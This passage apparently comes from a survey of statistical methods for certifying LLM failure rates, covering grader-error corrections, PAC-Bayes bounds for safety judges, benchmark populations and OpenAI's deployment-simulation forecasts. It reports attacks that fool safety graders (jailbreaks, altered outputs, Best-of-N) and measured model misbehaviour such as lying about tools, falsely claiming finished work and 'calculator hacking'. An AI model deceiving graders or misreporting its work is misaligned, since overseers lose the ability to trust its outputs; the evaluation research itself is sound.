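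According to the abstract, the method controls false certification in finite samples, but the theorem allows the error to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The proof relies on normal approximations, which the researchers say may lose precision with very small human-labelled samples or rare failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the TPR could not be estimated.

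One worked case shows how a classifier can be falsely certified. The classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the tolerance of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the grader happened to flag 9 of the 17 correct classifications, for an estimated FPR of 53%. This estimate raised the allowed flag rate to 67%, so the classifier passed with a flag rate of 44.7%. The correction formula gives a failure rate of −17% for these figures, and a negative estimate is a good reason to collect more human labels before trusting a pass.

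### When human labels alone do better

Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which the correction is worth using. When the large sample is big enough for its own error to be negligible, the condition can be rearranged to compare how many human labels the two tests need for the same chance of certifying a good model. The corrected test's requirement, as a multiple of the other's, is

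[ε² TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − ε)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)²]

| Tolerance | True failure rate | TPR | FPR | Human labels needed, relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 95% | 5% | 0.5 times |
| 25% | 15% | 95% | 25% | 2.3 times |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 12 times |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.7 times |

A grader that halves the human work at a tolerance of 25% multiplies it by 12 at a tolerance of 1%. When failures are rare, almost every output is acceptable, so a small error in the FPR can be as large as the failure rate. For the model that fails 0.5% of the time, a grader with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR below about 0.22% for the correction to save any labels. These figures are approximate, particularly for the rare failures, but most of the differences are too large for the imprecision to matter.

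Prediction-powered inference, a rival method, is less affected by this problem. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the grader's flag rates in the large and small samples. If the grader is poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method usually had more power than the corrected test. Like the corrected test, though, it gains little from a weak grader. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 2% and a failure rate of 0.5%, the best λ reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 16%.

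### Bounds for a grader chosen on the same data

Developers often try several graders and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. Doing this with Feng and colleagues' test requires separate data or a correction for multiple choices, because the chosen grader's error rates will look better than they are. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give a bound that allows this choice. They train a grader on labelled examples and compute its bound from the same examples.

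Their bound covers r, the probability that the grader's label is wrong on a new prompt and response. (A second version covers the squared error of the grader's stated probabilities.) It extends the idea of dividing the chance of error among candidates, as in the example of 20 languages, but the shares are unequal. Every possible grader has a description in bits, and a description of b bits gets a share of roughly 2⁻ᵇ. The shares add up to no more than 1, so the bounds for all the graders hold together with confidence 1 − β, and a developer can pick any of them after seeing the data. The bound is the largest r that satisfies

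r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ [b ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)]/n

where r̂ is the grader's error rate on the n labelled examples. The left side measures how far r is from r̂, and b includes a few extra bits that record the description's length.

A full language model would take billions of bits to describe. The researchers therefore start from an existing safety grader, fixed without using the labelled sample, and count only the bits needed to describe their changes to it. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, still took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its bound was 100% in every case. Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, can store the trained values and their scale in 80 bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. Recording which of 1,000 configurations was chosen adds 10 bits.

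The table gives the results for LoRA-GT across five graders, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The PAC-Bayes bounds are close to the measured error on the large datasets and loose on the small ones. With 792 examples and 100 bits, even a grader that made no mistakes would get a bound of 9.2%, whereas testing it on 792 fresh examples without a mistake would give 0.38%. Setting aside some labels for an ordinary test often gave a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. It did so once developers reserved about 10% of the data on the two small datasets, or 1% on Aegis. The PAC-Bayes bound has the advantage of leaving all the labels available for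 training.

A bound on total error also supports only a weak claim about the model being graded. The flagged rate f and the failure rate p can differ by at most r, so p is at most f + r. If a grader with a bound of 17% flags nothing, the failure rate could still be as high as 17%. A low total error also doesn't imply a high TPR. When a model fails 0.5% of the time, a grader that never flags anything has a total error of only 0.5%, but its TPR is zero.

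The bound holds only while the prompt distribution and the responding model's weights, system prompt and sampling settings stay fixed. If any of these changes, Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation on a labelled sample from the new distribution. The prompt distribution may include jailbreaks, as Egida does.

### Error rates that vary across the region

The corrections above use one TPR and one FPR for the whole input region. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains valid when the test prompts differ from the human-labelled ones, as long as the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the output is really a failure. But some failures are harder to recognise than others, and different prompts can change the mix of easy and hard failures, which can change the TPR.

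Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary and 10% are jailbreaks. The model fails on 0.1% of the ordinary prompts and 5% of the jailbreaks, or 0.59% overall. The grader has no false positives, but it catches 95% of the failures on ordinary prompts and only half of those on jailbreaks, so it flags 0.34% of outputs. A tester who measured the true positive rate on ordinary prompts would correct this to 0.35%, and with a large enough sample would wrongly conclude that the model fails less than 0.5% of the time.

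Human labels on a random sample from the full input distribution would fix this, because they estimate the right average TPR, 57%. But 1,000 such labels would include only about six failures, and the average would no longer be right if jailbreaks became more common. If the groups are known in advance, a tester can instead label extra jailbreak outputs and correct each group separately.

Measured error rates do vary this much. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the same grader was wrong on 2.3% of items from the film catalogue, 7.5% of those from Yelp and 21.8% of those from Amazon. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. The grader's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, barely better than guessing. In the same case study,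 correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the better model appear worse in one comparison, with high apparent confidence.

Jailbreaks are a particular concern because they change the style of outputs as well as their content. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two safety graders on 5.27 million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four graders on a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average they did slightly better than chance. Another grader had already flagged all of these outputs, which excluded most of the easy refusals, so the four graders would probably be more accurate on unfiltered outputs.

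An answer's style can affect a grader's verdict even without an attack. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise the share of harmful outputs a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. A developer who changes a model's tone could therefore lower its flagged rate without making it safer. When attackers altered the outputs to deceive the grader, some graders missed every harmful one.

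Some attacks also exploit false positives. Best-of-N sends many variants of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates as most harmful. If the grader has a false positive rate of 2% and its mistakes are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The attack would then appear to succeed on most requests, even if the model never gave a harmful response.

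*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends that researchers check a grader by hand, for instance on 100 examples, whenever they introduce a new attack or defence. A check of that size would reveal a grader that is wrong a quarter of the time, but it can't show that a grader is accurate enough for a claim with a 1% tolerance. Even if all 100 labels are correct, the error rate could still be up to 3% at 95% confidence.

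## Benchmark populations and operational profiles

A correct count of failures doesn't establish which population the test questions represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed the wider set of questions that resemble those in the benchmark. Software reliability engineering starts instead from the requests that users will make.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

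*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often report both under one name.

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. A tester can make the interval for benchmark accuracy as narrow as they like by running each question more times, because only the model's responses are random. The interval for generalized accuracy must also account for the random choice of questions, and rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

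Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 150 of a benchmark's 200 questions and a 35% chance on the other 50, for an average of 80%. The score on one randomly chosen question then has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.0925 comes from randomness in the model's responses and 0.0675 from differences between questions. The table gives the half-widths of approximate 95% intervals.

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
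|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.6 points |

With ten runs per question, the interval for generalized accuracy is almost three times as wide as the one for benchmark accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives ±5.5 points for a single run. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

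Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model, which makes more assumptions in return for narrower intervals. A simple model of this type is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly, a describes the language model's ability and b the question's easiness. The statistician estimates a separate a for each language model but treats every b as a random draw from one normal distribution with mean zero. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over that distribution. Analysts in other fields use the same technique when results come in groups. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes military trials in which a random term for each day absorbs day-to-day variation, so that the results generalize beyond the few days of testing.

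NIST's analysis covers 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The usual formula gave the widest intervals, a method that uses repeated runs of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The mixed model's gain depends on how well it describes the data, which evaluators can only partly check.

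The fitted model also shows where failures come from. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% on both a task with word problems about tables and a task about logical fallacies. Performance varied more from question to question in the table task, but repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results. Rerunning the fallacy questions would therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy more than rerunning the table questions.

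An average alone doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few questions or spread over all of them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the difference matters in practice because developers can target a fixed set of failing tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks in every run. The researchers ran each task five times to tell these cases apart.

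### A population of similar questions

An interval for generalized accuracy treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from the wider population. A few of the tests described so far have such a sample. LatentMD draws its prompts from a larger pool, and the fixed questions in the reading-comprehension tests came at random from a knowledge graph. But most benchmarks have no list of "similar questions" to draw from. Experts write or collect questions and then discard some. According to Princeton University's summary, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks attributes this part of the uncertainty to "hypothetical sampling of test items".

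How a benchmark's makers choose questions can matter more than how many they choose. Suppose the population is three-quarters easy questions and one-quarter hard ones, as in the example of 200 questions, but the makers drop half of the easy ones because existing models already answer them. The share of easy questions falls to 60%, and the model's expected score from 80% to 71%. A typical interval would run from 65% to 77% with 200 questions and from 69% to 73% with 2,000, so both would exclude the true score of 80%. A mixed model wouldn't correct the error, because it estimates the distribution of difficulty from the remaining questions.

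Testers can more easily defend a narrower population, which consists of further questions that the same writers would produce and select under the same rules. If the writers later produce a new batch, testers can check whether scores on the two batches agree.

### Choosing how many questions to run

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, ask how many of a benchmark's questions a tester needs to run. They assume the questions are an i.i.d. sample from the task. The tester states a margin of error and a confidence level, and Cer-Eval runs questions one at a time until its interval is narrow enough or the questions run out. As with a confidence sequence, the tester can look at the result after every answer.

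Cer-Eval tries to save questions by dividing them into groups within which the model's scores are similar. If a model gets nearly everything right in one group and nearly everything wrong in another, a modest sample from each is enough to estimate the average. The steps are:

1. Score a first batch of questions.
2. Sort the scored questions by their scores, and give every other question the label of the scored question whose text is most similar.
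3. Try several numbers of groups and keep the one that gives the narrowest overall interval.
4. Draw the next question from the group where one more answer would narrow the interval most, then repeat from step 2.

For GPT-4o on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, this saved 5% to 10% of the questions at the full benchmark's margin of error. At a margin 1.5 times as wide, it saved 30% to 40%. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's writing with a reference model's, it saved only 10% at the wider margin.

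A simpler method would have needed fewer questions than Cer-Eval at the wider margin, which is about 1.55 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. A tester who fixes the sample size in advance can guarantee that margin at 95% confidence with a Clopper–Pearson interval and at most about 4,100 random questions, 71% fewer than the full benchmark. Cer-Eval needs more questions partly because it lets the tester stop at any time or change the target, and partly because it uses looser inequalities that also cover graded scores.

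The theorem behind the savings assumes a suitable grouping is given, whereas Cer-Eval chooses its groups using scores already collected, which could make the intervals too narrow. Every interval in the experiments contained the true value, but each setting had only 20 repetitions. For the real benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used the full-dataset average as the true value, so the experiments test how well Cer-Eval estimates benchmark accuracy and provide no evidence about a wider population.

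Adding questions also doesn't reduce the error that arises when a particular model grader favours a particular system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates out this error, which only additional graders can reduce. If these preferences have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and one grader scores everything, the smallest difference between two systems that the test can detect at 95% confidence stays above 5.5 points, however many questions it contains.

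### Starting from use

In software reliability engineering, a demand is one complete request for a service, such as a customer's billing question or a signal to shut down a reactor. The operational profile gives the probability of each demand in actual use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic process for determining this profile and argues that developers should divide their resources among a product's functions according to how much people use them.

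The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes the population for software testing as every possible scenario of use, each weighted by how often it occurs. It suggests representing this population as a Markov chain between states of use. The random conversations in QRLLM have a similar structure, but the researchers chose the probabilities themselves instead of estimating them from users.

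For a system that acts only when called on, the basic measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

PFD = Σ P(x) O(x)

The sum runs over all demands x. P(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. For a language model with random responses, the failure probability q(x) replaces O(x), and the sum is the overall failure probability P from the first section, with the operational profile as the input distribution. If testers draw demands independently from the profile and reset the system between them, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit applies.

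### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers often aim instead to find faults so that developers can remove them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares this with driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds difficult. Testing to estimate reliability is more like the driving exam, which follows a set protocol to support a decision about the candidate. Fault-finding tests favour hard and suspicious cases, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in use.

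The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability as well. In Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation on average. Zhao works out what it would be worth to fix them. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. (A fault this rare can still come to light if many customers run the software. With 10,000 installations, it would cause about two failures a year.)

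Zhao places most hard benchmarks closer to fault-finding than to reliability testing, because their makers choose tasks to expose weaknesses. Tests that concentrate on risky cases can still support a reliability estimate if the testers know how often each type of case occurs in use. Suppose 1% of requests are risky, and testers run 500 risky and 500 ordinary ones. If 50 risky requests and one ordinary request fail, the raw failure rate is 5.1%. Weighting each type's failure rate by its share of actual use gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.3%. Weighting can't correct for types of request that the test left out.

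### HIP-LLM: reliability under uncertain weights

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from an operational profile. If the success rate per task is θ, this probability is θⁿ. A model that succeeds on 81% of tasks therefore has a 12% chance of completing ten in a row.

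HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. The overall success rate is the average of the subdomain rates, weighted by use. The weights can be fixed numbers or, if the assessor is unsure about future use, probability distributions.

Subdomains in the same domain share information. HIP-LLM assumes that their success rates cluster around a common mean μ, with a strength ν that works like a number of extra observations. If μ and ν were known, the estimate for a subdomain with C successes in N tasks would be

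(C + μν)/(N + ν)

Assessors seldom know either value, so they state ranges for their prior beliefs, and HIP-LLM reports the resulting range of answers, called an envelope. For example, an assessor might expect a success rate between 80% and 90% and give this belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. After 14 successes in 20 tasks, the formula gives 76% to 87%. After 1,400 successes in 2,000, it gives 70.1% to 71.0%. The envelope shows how much the answer depends on the assessor's beliefs, within the range the assessor considered. It can't replace a confidence limit, because with little data the whole envelope can lie above the observed rate of 70%.

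In the experiments, changing the benchmark weights had a large effect on GPT-4o's average score and a small effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, respectively. The table gives the weighted averages for three mixes that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined.

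| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's 55.2% score may be a mistake. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model, scored 82% on the same questions. The paper also reports an overall success rate of at least 80% for every model, but the weighted average of GPT-4o's four published scores is 68%. The effect of the mix follows from arithmetic, so it holds even if the score is wrong, but this example shouldn't count as evidence about GPT-4o.

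The researchers had no usage data, so the weights are also stand-ins, set in proportion to the number of questions in each dataset. This made reading 85% of use and coding 15%. The researchers also simulated models with known success rates to compare HIP-LLM with simpler methods. In the simulation with more data, two of HIP-LLM's three published median ranges lie entirely below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the comparison doesn't establish how accurate HIP-LLM is.

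### Voting among several models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extends HIP-LLM to systems made of several models. It studies software that reads a chemical's page on a European Union website and lists the chemical's official hazard codes. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps every code that a majority report. An answer counts as a failure if its set of codes differs from the official one.

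They first estimate each model's failure probability, then calculate how often the vote fails. Let v be the probability that the voting software itself fails, and Φ the probability that at least two of the three models fail. The system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v)Φ

Adding more models can't bring this below v. The formula is slightly pessimistic when all three models respond, because two models that leave out different codes don't outvote the third on either code.

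The researchers tested each model ten times on each of nine substances. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard code and 80% would concern substances with several. They set v at 0.1%.

| System | Failed runs | Envelope for failure probability | Envelope for ten requests without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
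| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Majority vote, calculated | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The vote was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one. GPT-5-mini never failed, so the vote's calculated failures come mainly from the other two models outvoting it. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 4% of runs.

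In fact they never failed together. The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. That left two models that had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. The formula doesn't cover this situation. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should test the combining rule, including what it does when a model is unavailable. If the voting software failed on 5% of requests, the system would be hardly better than Gemini alone.

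The envelopes are too narrow because they treat ten runs on one substance as ten separate requests. All of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. When the researchers counted each substance once, the envelope widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote, so the two can't be distinguished from these data. Even if the nine substances had been a random sample, which they weren't, zero failures in nine would still leave a 95% upper limit of 28%.

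The paper also gives a formula for uncertainty about how a system is used. If m of the M requests in a log are of a certain type, the type's expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior belief. With s = 2 and 10 requests of that type out of 50, the range is 19% to 23%. This range covers only uncertainty about the prior belief. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same log runs from 10% to 34%, so anyone who relies on the narrower range will overstate how well they know the operational profile.

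The case study didn't use a log. When the researchers instead let the share of single-code substances vary from 5% to 35%, the vote's envelope widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the width therefore came from limited evidence about the models. The profile would matter more if failure rates differed more between types of request.

### One model, two users

Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user and the use as well as the model. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short factual questions and 5% of contract reviews. Amira's requests are 95% questions and 5% contracts, and Ben's are the reverse.

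| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per task | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35% | 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.76% |
| Chance of 100 tasks without a failure | 71% | 0.8% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of the two types of task would give a failure probability of 2.55%, which is seven times Amira's true figure and about half of Ben's. With 25 failures in 1,000 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit would be about 3.5%. This limit is valid for the benchmark's mix of tasks, but Ben's failure probability is above it.

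Separate limits for the two tasks would serve both users. Suppose the model fails none of the 500 questions and 25 of the 500 contract reviews. At 97.5% confidence each, the limits are 0.74% and 7.3%. Both hold together with 95% confidence, so they can be weighted to match any mix of the two tasks, which gives limits of 1.1% for Amira and 7.0% for Ben. A test of 1,000 tasks drawn from Amira's own mix would give her a tighter limit of 0.77% if the model failed three. Deployment simulation, which tests a model on real conversations, is one way to approximate such a mix.

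According to Zhao, users with the same mix of tasks can still experience different failure rates because they have different requirements. One customer may count a referral to a human agent as a success and another as a failure. Users may also phrase the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile that lists only types of task leaves out this variation, so testers would also need to know how often users choose each wording.

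General comparisons between models can still be useful. If one model fails less often than another on every type of task, it is more reliable for every mix of tasks, provided users agree on what counts as a failure. On the published reading scores, GPT-4o would beat Sonnet 4.5 only for a user whose questions were less than about 3% RACE-H. The operational profile matters for choosing a model when each candidate is better at something, and it always matters for deciding whether the chosen model is reliable enough.

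Zhao gives a hypothetical example of that decision, in which a company uses a language model to handle billing disputes. The company accepts a version of the service only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures per conversation, for its own customers, is below 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company can't accept the version, although the true rate could still be below 2.5%. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,500 conversations in total to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

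## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has a record of what its users ask, which is a good approximation to the operational profile of its next model. OpenAI replays recent conversations through an unreleased model, counts the failures, and uses the result to forecast the failure rate after release. It calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened in real use for models in the GPT-5 series.

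### From old conversations to a forecast

Let Y be the model now in use and X the candidate to replace it. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to that message. This opening part is the prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
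4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure. The share of X's replies that it flags, written r(X→Y), is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X to get the actual rate, r(X).

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The study excluded temporary chats, company accounts, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic, and a business that uses the model through the API can't use them to determine its own failure rate.

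The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the outcome, so a close match between them doesn't show that the labels are right.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but the team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day. The revision didn't improve every forecast. The earlier forecast for harassment, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), was about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 37, and the measured rate was 63.

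### How close the forecasts came

One baseline was OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models fail. It covers nine of the content categories. When a category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

In three of their six misses, the challenging prompts produced no extremist content from either model, and the scoring counted these ties as wrong predictions. Without the extremism category, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8 for simulation. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the overall figures, 20 of 27 for simulation and 16 of 27 for the prompts, are a better guide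 to how far to trust a new forecast.

Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
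| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 category-model pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from the wide range of the rates. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in an evaluation, so any method that knows which failures are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both had a median error of about 1.5-fold.

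Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this baseline, which assumes the failure rate stays the same as last time. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures, then averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 categories. The data don't support the hypothesis, because simulation would have done at least this well 66% of the time if each category's difference had been equally likely to favour either method (p = 0.66).

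That score gives common failures the most weight, and without the fabricated-facts category the average would have favoured simulation. Someone had earlier entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, and p was 0.20 before the researchers corrected this. They also corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts baseline. Simulation still had the better average score on those nine categories (p = 0.047), but they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

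Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because assuming no change is necessarily off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second. Still, assuming no change can never reveal a new problem in advance, whereas simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

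### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Simulation forecast a steep fall in the rate for GPT-5.4, from the previous 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7. The rate instead tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so the previous rate would have been a better forecast.

Sampling error can't explain this. Three cases in 200,000 conversations would give roughly the forecast rate, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The real rate was eight times the upper end of that interval.

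The developer wants r(5.4), the rate at which GPT-5.4 fails in real use. The interval is for r(5.4→5.2), the rate at which GPT-5.4 fails in the simulation on conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, so it could be valid and still exclude r(5.4). A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not reduce the difference between the two rates.

The ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two factors:

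r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The first factor measures the effect of changed traffic by comparing two simulations of GPT-5.4 that differ only in whether the prefixes come from conversations with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The second measures how faithful the simulation is by comparing simulated and real replies from the same model to the same kind of traffic. The two errors can cancel. If changed traffic halved the forecast and the simulation doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right.

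For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold, so the simulation must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this.

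Failure rates also depend on traffic. Within a single deployment, they often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Separating simulation error from sampling error

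A developer can measure the simulation's faithfulness before releasing anything, by simulating the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with its real failure rate. Sampling error will make the two differ somewhat even if the simulation is perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a formula for how much. If the simulation contains k₁ failures and the real sample k₂, chance alone keeps the two rates within a factor of

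exp(1.645 √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

of each other about 90% of the time. With ten failures in each sample, the factor is 2.1, so a twofold gap could easily be noise. With 1,000 in each, it is 1.08, and even a 1.2-fold gap would point to a fault in the simulation.

When OpenAI ran this check on GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which was mostly consistent with noise. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5-fold, and several categories fell outside the range that noise would explain.

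OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, therefore compare a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, their ratio is still correct. OpenAI predicted that the new model would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than GPT-5.5. It used a significance level of 10% without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the changes it reports may be due to chance.

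The distortion may also differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations had produced false positives, and had perhaps affected the two models unequally. After making the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI changed its simulation so much that, by its own account, it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates, so their accuracy remains unsettled. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are still the main test of the method in which the researchers didn't know the outcome beforehand.

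### Failures nobody has listed

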